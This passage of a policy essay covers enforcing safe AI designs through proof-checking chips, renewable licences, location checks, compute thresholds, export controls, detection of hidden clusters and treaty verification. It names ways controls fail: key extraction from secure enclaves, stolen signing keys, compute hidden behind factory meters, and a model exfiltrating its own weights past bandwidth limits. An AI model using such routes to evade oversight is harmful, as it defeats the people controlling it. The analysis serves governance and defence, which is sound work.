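4. If the proof passes, the program can run as often as the owner likes with no further checks. If it fails, the computer rejects the program.

Take a program that may write only to slots 0 to 99 of the computer's memory. It starts a counter i at 0. As long as i is below 100, it writes a zero into slot i and then adds 1 to i. The producer's proof relies on a fact that is true at the start of every round, 0 ≤ i ≤ 100:

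- At the beginning i = 0, so the fact holds.
- If the fact holds and i < 100, then i is at most 99, so the write is allowed. After the program adds 1, i is at most 100, so the fact still holds.

The program therefore never writes outside its own memory, however long it runs. If an attacker changes the program to continue while i is below 101, the computer would need a proof that i is at most 99 in every round. That is false when i = 100, so no valid proof exists and the altered program never runs. If the attacker changes the limit to 50 instead, the proof might still pass, but the altered program is also safe. Necula showed that, in general, either the checker detects tampering or the tampering does no harm.

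The owner has to trust only the safety policy and the checking software, not the producer. The central part of that software can be a couple of pages of code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) reports a test of the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters were about ten times as fast as those written for the standard system of the time, which checked each filter's memory use while it ran.

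The proofs were difficult to produce. Necula doubted that the approach used for the filters would work for programs of a realistic size. AI has largely removed this obstacle for some properties. Anthropic notes that the proofs Claude wrote for 123 software libraries in 2026 are about compiled code. Necula's checker was designed for code in this form.

### Extending the idea to AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry a proof of safety, with stricter requirements for more dangerous uses. They apply the same principle to other machines. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the scheme, they would have to defeat three checks: the chips would not run an uncertified AI program, the DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence without a proof that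 it was safe, and the drones would not take off.

The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With only two choices at each step, a 100-step proof would be one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰, but a checker only has to read the 100 steps. People could therefore use a proof from an AI system they don't trust, as long as the AI didn't also write the checker. Proofs are easier to find if somebody can divide the problem, because two separate 50-step proofs involve only 2 × 2⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

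Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect the certified systems to be ordinary code. A neural network would learn a task, and AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code with a proof. They expect little or no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are better than other programs at learning but not at carrying out what they have learned. This is speculative, since nobody has turned a frontier model into code that people can read. If that turned out to be impossible, the certified systems would be much weaker than the uncertified ones, and the safety tax would be enormous.

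They also argue that proof is the only route to controllable AGI. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently clever machine might find that way. The argument is valid for a mathematical description of a computer, but it doesn't show that control requires a proof. A true property might have only proofs that are too long to write down, and a violation might exist that no machine could find in the lifetime of the universe.

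### What has to be true for a chip to enforce the safe design

Enforcing the rule through chips requires people to write down a property worth proving and to prove that a trained model has it. The chip must also confirm that it is running the program the proof covers, and its owner must be unable to alter the chip. As of late 2026, engineers can partly meet each of these requirements.

People can specify narrow properties, such as that nobody can log in without a valid password. But Russell testified in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem. Tolmach and Klaus describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate some of the company's software into a formal language, which led to 16 bug fixes, but they note that doing this doesn't establish that the software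 is correct.

Proofs about trained networks exist only for fairly small ones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 artificial neurons. An alternative is to prove things about a model's answers. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system return each answer with a proof that a machine can check. This would work for questions such as whether a program sorts a list correctly. It would be much harder for advice on a merger or a medical complaint, where nobody can define mathematically what makes an answer good.

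Methods for confirming which program is running are more advanced. A chip can calculate a short fingerprint of a model's weights, which changes if anybody alters them, and compare it with the fingerprint on the certificate. Some AI chips already produce signed reports about their own state for a similar purpose. In principle, cryptography could confirm this without special hardware, but Ammann and Dalrymple consider such methods far too expensive for AI. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, they propose putting a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and adding a separate processor to check claims about what the chip is doing.

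No chip on sale is tamper-proof against an owner with time and good equipment. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Intel's secure enclaves, which are protected areas for secret data, as an example of progress. In 2025, researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that extracted secret keys from the enclaves of recent Intel and AMD processors. Their attack, called TEE.fail, required physical access to the server, which a holdout would have if it owned the server.

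Chips could erase their keys when sensors detect tampering. But as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge, an attacker could then set off the sensors deliberately to disable somebody else's machines. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through each chip. Each block would check separately for an up-to-date authorisation and block essential functions without one. Suppose an attacker has to disable 1,000 blocks one at a time, and each attempt has a 99% chance of leaving the chip intact. The chance of success is then

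0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

With a single lock it would be 99%. However, the extra blocks give no protection if they all share a design flaw or if the attacker steals the key that authorises them.

### Harm is hard to write down

Critics of provable safety think that even much better chips would not make it possible to prove the property that matters. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs in the program would not cause a failure, but it did not guarantee that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

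Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be impossible even to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

One commenter on the essay replied that nobody needs to simulate a human body, because a DNA synthesiser could have a much narrower guarantee that it can't produce certain known pathogens. This is a good reply for known dangers, but a hostile designer would look for a pathogen that isn't on the list. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, shares Großmann's doubts about relying on a world model and would rather people spent the time working out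 which threats worry them.

The critics are probably right about general harm, but their argument doesn't rule out every use of a chip lock. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm will be incomplete, and favours limits that hardware can physically enforce. A lock could enforce useful limits that don't require a definition of harm, such as how much data leaves a server, how many chips work together, or how long a model runs before somebody has to renew its permission.

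Take the limit on data. If a server can send out only one megabit per second, copying a model of 1,000 gigabytes takes

(8 × 10¹² bits)/(10⁶ bits per second) = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

That is still enough to send thousands of words every second, so the server could serve its customers normally, while a thief, or the model itself, would need three months to get a copy out. Such limits would make some of Russell's red lines enforceable before anybody knows how to prove the rest, though they would not make a model beneficial.

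### Measures available sooner

A lock that checks proofs is years away because it needs new chips and new mathematics, but governments can already require developers to report large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

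The two requirements supported each other. At full speed, a cluster exactly at the limit could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would not have to be reported but could finish the same run in about four months, and the government would learn of the run only if the developer reported it. A rule that relies on developers' honesty catches few holdouts, so an independent record of the hardware is valuable.

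A government could create that record by licensing data centres. In his 2023 testimony, Russell also recommended registering hardware. A data centre's licence could require its operator to identify customers, record how much compute each one uses, and refuse to host unapproved models above a certain size. Regulators could then compare chipmakers' sales with the chips that data centres declare, and a growing gap would be the clearest sign that licensing was failing. If companies had sold a million chips in a country and its data centres declared 900,000, investigators would have 100,000 to look for.

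A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and installs it in a decoy.

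The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, announced optional software for this in December 2025. In December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to the Washington Sun's "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls".

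A location check would help to enforce the export controls that the United States has applied to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority" (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

But a company barred from importing chips may still be able to use them abroad. Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access". The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot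 expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips in overseas data centres. If that is accurate, controlling chips can considerably slow even a well-funded developer that has never owned them.

These controls serve national rivalry more than safety. A Chinese company that wanted to use the safe design would face the same restrictions as one that didn't, and an American holdout would face none. The controls might even make a holdout more likely, because a government that believes a rival is trying to cripple it has more reason to race. To promote the safe design, the United States could grant licences to foreign developers who agree to use it and let outsiders check that they do.

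Chips that need a renewed licence would be harder to misuse than chips that only report their location. If a chip stopped working unless it received a signed renewal every 30 days, a thief could use it for a month at most, and a nine-month training run would need about nine renewals. The regulator could withhold the next renewal if the operator had broken the rules.

### How a threshold wears away

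All of these measures need a definition of a large training run or a large cluster, and any fixed number will go out of date, like the thresholds in the laws on frontier AI. How soon depends on how fast training methods improve.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the compute needed fell slightly faster, to a third each year, a system that took 10²⁶ operations to train would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later. The table shows how many operations the same system would need at each rate.

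| Years from now | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² |

After five years, the fastest rate in the table gives a figure about 200 times lower than the slowest. Progress may also have sped up since 2024. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate is for using models rather than training them, so it can't simply replace the table's rates, but it is a reason not to rely on the slowest one.

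An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Ten thousand of them would need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Three years later, at the central rate, 1,000 of the same chips could train an equally capable system in about four months. They would cost $30 million at $30,000 each, which many companies and some criminals could afford. They would also draw only about 1.5 megawatts, so inspectors could easily mistake the site for an ordinary factory.

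A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. But a lower threshold covers more developers, eventually including universities and small companies doing harmless work. A threshold based on what a system can do would stay useful for longer, but nobody can measure that before training, when it is easiest to intervene. A regulator should probably use compute to decide which developers to examine, then use tests of the finished system to decide what to do next. Even then, as costs fall, compute controls would only delay a determined holdout. The delay is worth having if people use it to make the safe design cheaper or to prepare for an attack.

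### The chips already sold

A lock in new chips does nothing about old ones. Epoch AI's "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026) estimates how fast the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. Suppose this continues, and every chip sold from tomorrow has a lock. After t years, chips without locks would account for a share of

2^(−12t/9)

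of all the computing power ever sold. This is 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Rapid growth helps here, since it makes the old stock relatively less important, and some of the old chips will have worn out.

The share is less reassuring if the holdout needs only a small part of it. By the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of more than ten million H100s. The 10,000 chips in the example are at most 0.1% of that, and better methods will let their owner do more with them each year. Chips would therefore need locks before dangerous systems become cheap to train, and each year of delay adds more unlocked chips than the year before.

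Governments could register the largest existing clusters and buy back old chips when companies replace them, so that the chips don't go to unknown buyers. An update to the chips' built-in software might add a weaker lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* refers to an earlier design of this kind that would use chips' existing security features, but notes that it could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. A holdout could also refuse to install the update.

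Russell accepts that switching to machines that run only certified software would take a huge effort. He suggests that software companies could speed up the switch by releasing new versions that work only on such machines. He also expects the change to get rid of ordinary malware, which could not carry a proof of safety, and that might make customers want the new machines. Neither incentive would affect a developer who writes their own software and keeps a warehouse of old chips.

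### Surveillance, power and stolen keys

A chip lock meant to stop developers who refuse the safe design could also be used against any other customer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. Days later its head of security, David Reber, argued that building in a "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose one, since foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can turn off.

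The danger depends on the kind of lock. A chip that checks a proof can work offline, so it need not reveal what its owner is doing, and nobody can switch it off remotely. Reporting a chip's location reveals less than recording everything its users ask, but an enemy could still use the location to decide which buildings to bomb. A chip that needs a renewed licence gives the most power to whoever signs the renewals, who could shut down, or threaten to shut down, hospitals and banks as well as holdouts.

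Thieves would want the signing keys too. In 2010 somebody published the master key to HDCP, a system in televisions and disc players that prevents people from copying films. Anyone with the right skills could then make a device that the system accepted, and the manufacturers could not change the key in the hundreds of millions of devices already in use. Russell compares his proposal with this sort of copy protection, which usually works well enough for films because a few pirates do limited damage, but a single leak could be enough for dangerous AI to do serious harm.

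One protection is to divide the authority. Suppose five organisations in different countries each hold a key, and a renewal needs signatures from any three. If thieves have an independent 2% chance per year of stealing each key, the chance that they get at least three is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%,

compared with 2% for a single key. Three organisations would also have to refuse before the chips stopped working, so no single government could shut them down. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder still, but any one of the five could then turn off every chip. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which would be false if all five bought their security from the same company.

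A system based on proofs needs no licensing authority, which Russell considers one of its main advantages. But someone still has to write the safety policy that the proofs must satisfy, and a government that controlled the policy could forbid programs that encrypt messages or criticise its leaders. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest adding rules for changing the policy, such as requiring a vote. They also warn that the first company to build superintelligence might capture its own government, and a vote would offer little protection if that company controlled the voters.

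The benefits seem to outweigh these dangers for large clusters of specialised chips, which have few owners and little to do with private life. Regulators could start with registration and location checks, then add renewable licences with divided keys for the biggest clusters. Extending a lock to laptops and phones would put far more people under someone else's control and be hard to justify unless small machines could run something catastrophic. Russell's warning about open-weight models suggests they might soon be able to.

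This approach depends on advanced chips having few suppliers. Export controls give China a strong reason to make its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the chipmaking machine that is hardest to build, which only the Dutch company ASML had made before. A government with its own factories can leave the lock out of its chips, so other countries would have to persuade it to include one and find a way to check that it had.

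## Bringing other countries in and checking that they comply

A government can itself be a holdout, and no court or regulator has authority over it. Private developers can also move abroad, much as shipowners register over 40% of the world's merchant tonnage in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, largely for low taxes and light rules. A catastrophe that began in a country without the rule would spread beyond its borders, so governments need an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps it.

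### The choice between two states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models the problem as a game between two countries. Each develops AGI either at a careful pace or at an accelerated one, which means spending less on reducing risk. One of them gets AGI first, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

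Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. A country can then expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 60 | 36 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 84 − c | 60 − c |

Accelerating always gains a country 24, because it improves the odds of being first. Against a careful rival it also costs c, but against an accelerating rival it costs nothing extra, since both countries already face the danger. If c = 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c = 40, accelerating against a careful rival is worth only 44, so two careful countries have no reason to change. In general, the dilemma exists when

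(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When c is larger than that, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do whatever the other does. Once both are accelerating, they will keep accelerating however frightened they are, just as two careful countries will stay careful. A country that thinks its rival will be careful with probability b should be careful only if b × c > 24. With c = 40, it has to be more than 60% sure that its rival will be careful.

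Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 40, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second does better by following. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, and list this as a limitation. This limitation is serious in 2026. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control.

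Detection can make up for weak fear. Extend the game so that a careful country has a probability d of noticing that its rival has accelerated, early enough to accelerate too and restore even odds. Cheating then pays only if

24(1 − d) > c.

With c = 10, a detection rate above 58% makes careful development stable. The calculation assumes that the country can catch up completely, so late detection helps much less.

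Timing matters in another way. In a repeated version of the game, countries earn returns from ordinary AI every year until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given year, C the yearly return when both are careful, and F the return from accelerating against a careful rival. Careful development is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × (24 − c) < C − F.

With c = 10, the yearly benefit of being careful must exceed that of accelerating by at least 1.6 if the yearly chance of AGI is 10%, and by 14 if it is 50%. Countries should therefore find it easier to agree while AGI still seems some way off.

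A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), has more pessimistic results. In its simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Repeating the game and allowing pre-emptive strikes both make the outcome worse. The countries have a reason to cooperate only once the model includes shared existential risks that build up over time. These models can't predict what real governments will do, but in all of them restraint depends on a belief in shared danger.

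### What an agreement has to settle

The parties first have to decide what to limit. They could cap the size of training runs, cap what models can do, or require the safe design above a certain size. The last option forbids the least, but inspectors would have to know what was running on every large cluster.

The United States and China would have to join, and so would the countries that control the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the supply depends on the Dutch firm ASML, one company in Taiwan that makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Countries without large clusters could join later, as long as nobody could move chips there in the meantime.

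Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can tolerate. In 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, not figures from technical experts. The talks on a full ban failed, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

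Finally, the agreement has to specify what happens after a breach. If the only response is for everyone else to drop the safe design, one violation could restart the race. A better response would start with a demand for an explanation and an inspection within days, followed by a cutoff of chips and cloud services. Other states could leave the agreement only if the breach continued.

### Finding hidden computers

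Koopmanschap and Barten divide compliance checking into three jobs: checking that known data centres follow the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They think current methods could handle the first two, but expect the search for hidden chips to be the first to fail as the compute needed for dangerous training falls.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
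|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Who bought chips, and gaps between sales and declarations | Smuggled chips and secret production |
| Satellite images | Large sites, especially their cooling equipment | Sites drawing less than about 10 megawatts |
| Power monitoring | Steady loads from as few as 16 chips | Private generators, and clusters behind a factory's meter |
| Inspections | What is inside a building, including hidden rooms | Buildings that nobody suspects |
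| Whistleblowers | Small or scattered sites, and what they are for | Projects whose staff are few, loyal or afraid |
| Intelligence | Plans, purchases and private messages | Well-guarded projects; it can also be wrong |

Chip records still have large gaps. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total. Governments with access to customer records should be able to account for more. Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

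Monitoring electricity use can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and they run day and night. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), even a cluster this small is easy to spot if it has its own meter, because most businesses use much less power at night. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used similar methods to reduce electricity theft by cannabis growers by over 80%. The growers had been stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as a 16-chip cluster.

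A more careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a factory that already used a lot of power, and inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Splitting the chips among more sites makes each site harder to detect but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If 20,000 chips were hidden in ten factories, inspectors choosing sites at random would have to visit about 26% of all possible hosts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster. If the same chips were spread over 1,250 buildings, with 16 in each, inspectors would have to visit only 0.24% of possible hosts for the same chance, though many more buildings could hide a cluster that small. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the work is comparable to the roughly 30,000 inspections that the US workplace safety agency makes each year.

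Inspectors also have a deadline. A secret training run that takes too long is pointless, because somebody who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Parshall uses a formula in which the longest run worth starting depends on the yearly growth in what a dollar buys in hardware, in the efficiency of training methods, and in spending. If an agreement had slowed these to 6%, 50% and 3%, the limit would be

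1/(ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years.

At today's rates, improvements in chips and methods alone would reduce it to less than nine months. A check that takes a year might then find only the finished model.

Power monitoring works best against private developers, because a cheating government could withhold or falsify data from its own grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most specific estimate of what a state could hide. It estimates with 80% confidence, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group assumes competent American enforcement and a Chinese effort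 that begins a year before the deal, and says it remains very uncertain.

If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, that would be between 20,000 and 280,000 chips. Parshall calculates that 20,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years under generous assumptions. At the 40% efficiency of a typical run, the same job would take about 40,000. California's law applies from 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of that size. Inspectors could therefore account for 99% of all chips and still miss a project big enough to matter.

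People who know about a secret project may therefore be the best source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers could be effective even if a developer evaded searches for large sites by spreading its training over many small clusters. The history of biological and nuclear weapons supports this.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, a permanent member, could veto any action.

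The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Part of the programme was Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories created in the early 1970s that supposedly made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

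Abraham and colleagues cite the Convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves because they recognised a shared danger. This fits the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet case better supports their other point, that restraint needs a way to check compliance. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans had secretly kept their programme, and without inspections the Americans could not prove otherwise. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could object to inspections on the same grounds.

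### Inspectors who came late

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The agency aims to notice within about a month if enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb goes missing, because a state could turn the material into a weapon in a few weeks.

In the 1980s the agency regularly inspected Iraq, but only at sites the government had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a complex they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples in states that accept it. But outsiders still made some of the biggest discoveries. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment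 plant at Natanz.

Inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration, but enforcement failed. Within months of their first visits in 1992, samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Still, only nine countries have them today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s. Inspections, though imperfect, probably helped to keep the number down, along with alliances and sanctions.

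Training a frontier model is easier to detect than making a biological weapon. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of germs from a tiny sample, using equipment that any vaccine maker owns, while a frontier developer needs thousands of chips from a few factories. Inspectors could track those chips much as they track uranium.

In other ways AI is harder to check than nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium leaves traces an inspector can pick up with a cotton swab, but a chip training a forbidden model looks just like a chip running a chatbot. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not changed much since 1945, whereas the compute needed to train a given model falls every year. Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems can't be counted like missiles, and that tests of their abilities are imprecise. A trained model is also even easier to copy than a germ is to grow, so the people enforcing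 an agreement would have to catch most violations before training ends.

### Proposals to halt or slow training

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and put nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities. Only clusters smaller than about 16 H100s could go unregistered. Discovering a safe design would be a reason to relax the ban. Until then, states would have to give up most of the benefits of better AI, and inspectors would have to look for small sites, which are the hardest to find, because the threshold is so low.

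AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China would keep training AI, but at the same speed and in view of each other. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two countries would take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side could audit. They would agree on a capability limit and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They would spend the following years making AI safe, ideally by replacing today's systems with mathematical ones that people can prove things about, so Plan A could end with a safe design.

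The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Past arms agreements suggest the deal might not last much longer than that. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, until the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. If Plan A collapsed, both countries would have far more chips than when it began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side would therefore be able to destroy the chips the other had added, either with remote kill switches or by bombing data centres in third countries. The United States might build data centres in Mongolia, for example, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

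Supporters call the plan "trustless" because each side can check the other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that both sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the initial declarations of how many chips exist. He also argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but gives neither state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and leaders change. He is right about trust but overstates the second point, because in the RAND game a better chance of detection makes cheating less rewarding, which gives a state a reason to stay.

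People also disagree about what a country that cheats would want. The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of winning at under 10% and concludes that it wouldn't be worth starting. A commenter replied that China might gain merely by slowing the United States down. The objection is good, since a state could sign the deal for that reason and run a secret project as a bonus.

### Threatening sabotage

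In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a plan that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. This threat is meant to deter every state from trying. The three argue that the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

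The plan has the advantage that it can restrain a government that would never sign a treaty. But states would still have to detect the project, and a mistake could start a war. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is making a secret bid. Intelligence agencies would notice 80% of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is then

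(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

About seven in ten alarms would be false, and a state that acted on all of them would mostly attack projects that had broken no rule. Inspections could reduce these mistakes, so deterrence works better alongside an agreement than in place of one.

Sabotage would also do little to promote the safe design. Rivals would attack a project because it was a bid for dominance, and they might fear a reliable superintelligence under one government's control more than an unreliable one. A state might even abandon the safe design to finish before anybody could attack.

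### Where talks stand

Trump and Xi agreed on a first step in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government used nearly the same words but called the technology AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

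In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These agreements do not limit training or create inspections. The incident channel could still be valuable, because a government that can explain an accident quickly is less likely to have it mistaken for an attack.

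The United Nations includes almost every country but has less power over the countries that matter most. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or punish anyone. The panel could help governments form a common view of the danger, which the RAND model suggests they need. But the Trump administration told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected central international control of AI.

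### Would a shared safe design help?

MIRI's treaty asks states to give up powerful AI for an unknown period. A safe design would let them keep most of the benefits, which should make an agreement much easier to accept. In the RAND game, a good design narrows the advantage of accelerating. If a careful country's chance of beating an accelerating rival rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain from accelerating falls from 24 to

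(0.5 − 0.4) × (100 − 20) = 8.

With c = 10, the prisoner's dilemma disappears.

However, the design might also make leaders less afraid of racing, which would be risk compensation between governments. If they believed that c was only 5, accelerating would again seem worthwhile, because 8 is more than 5. The safe design therefore helps only if it reduces the gain from racing below the danger leaders still perceive.

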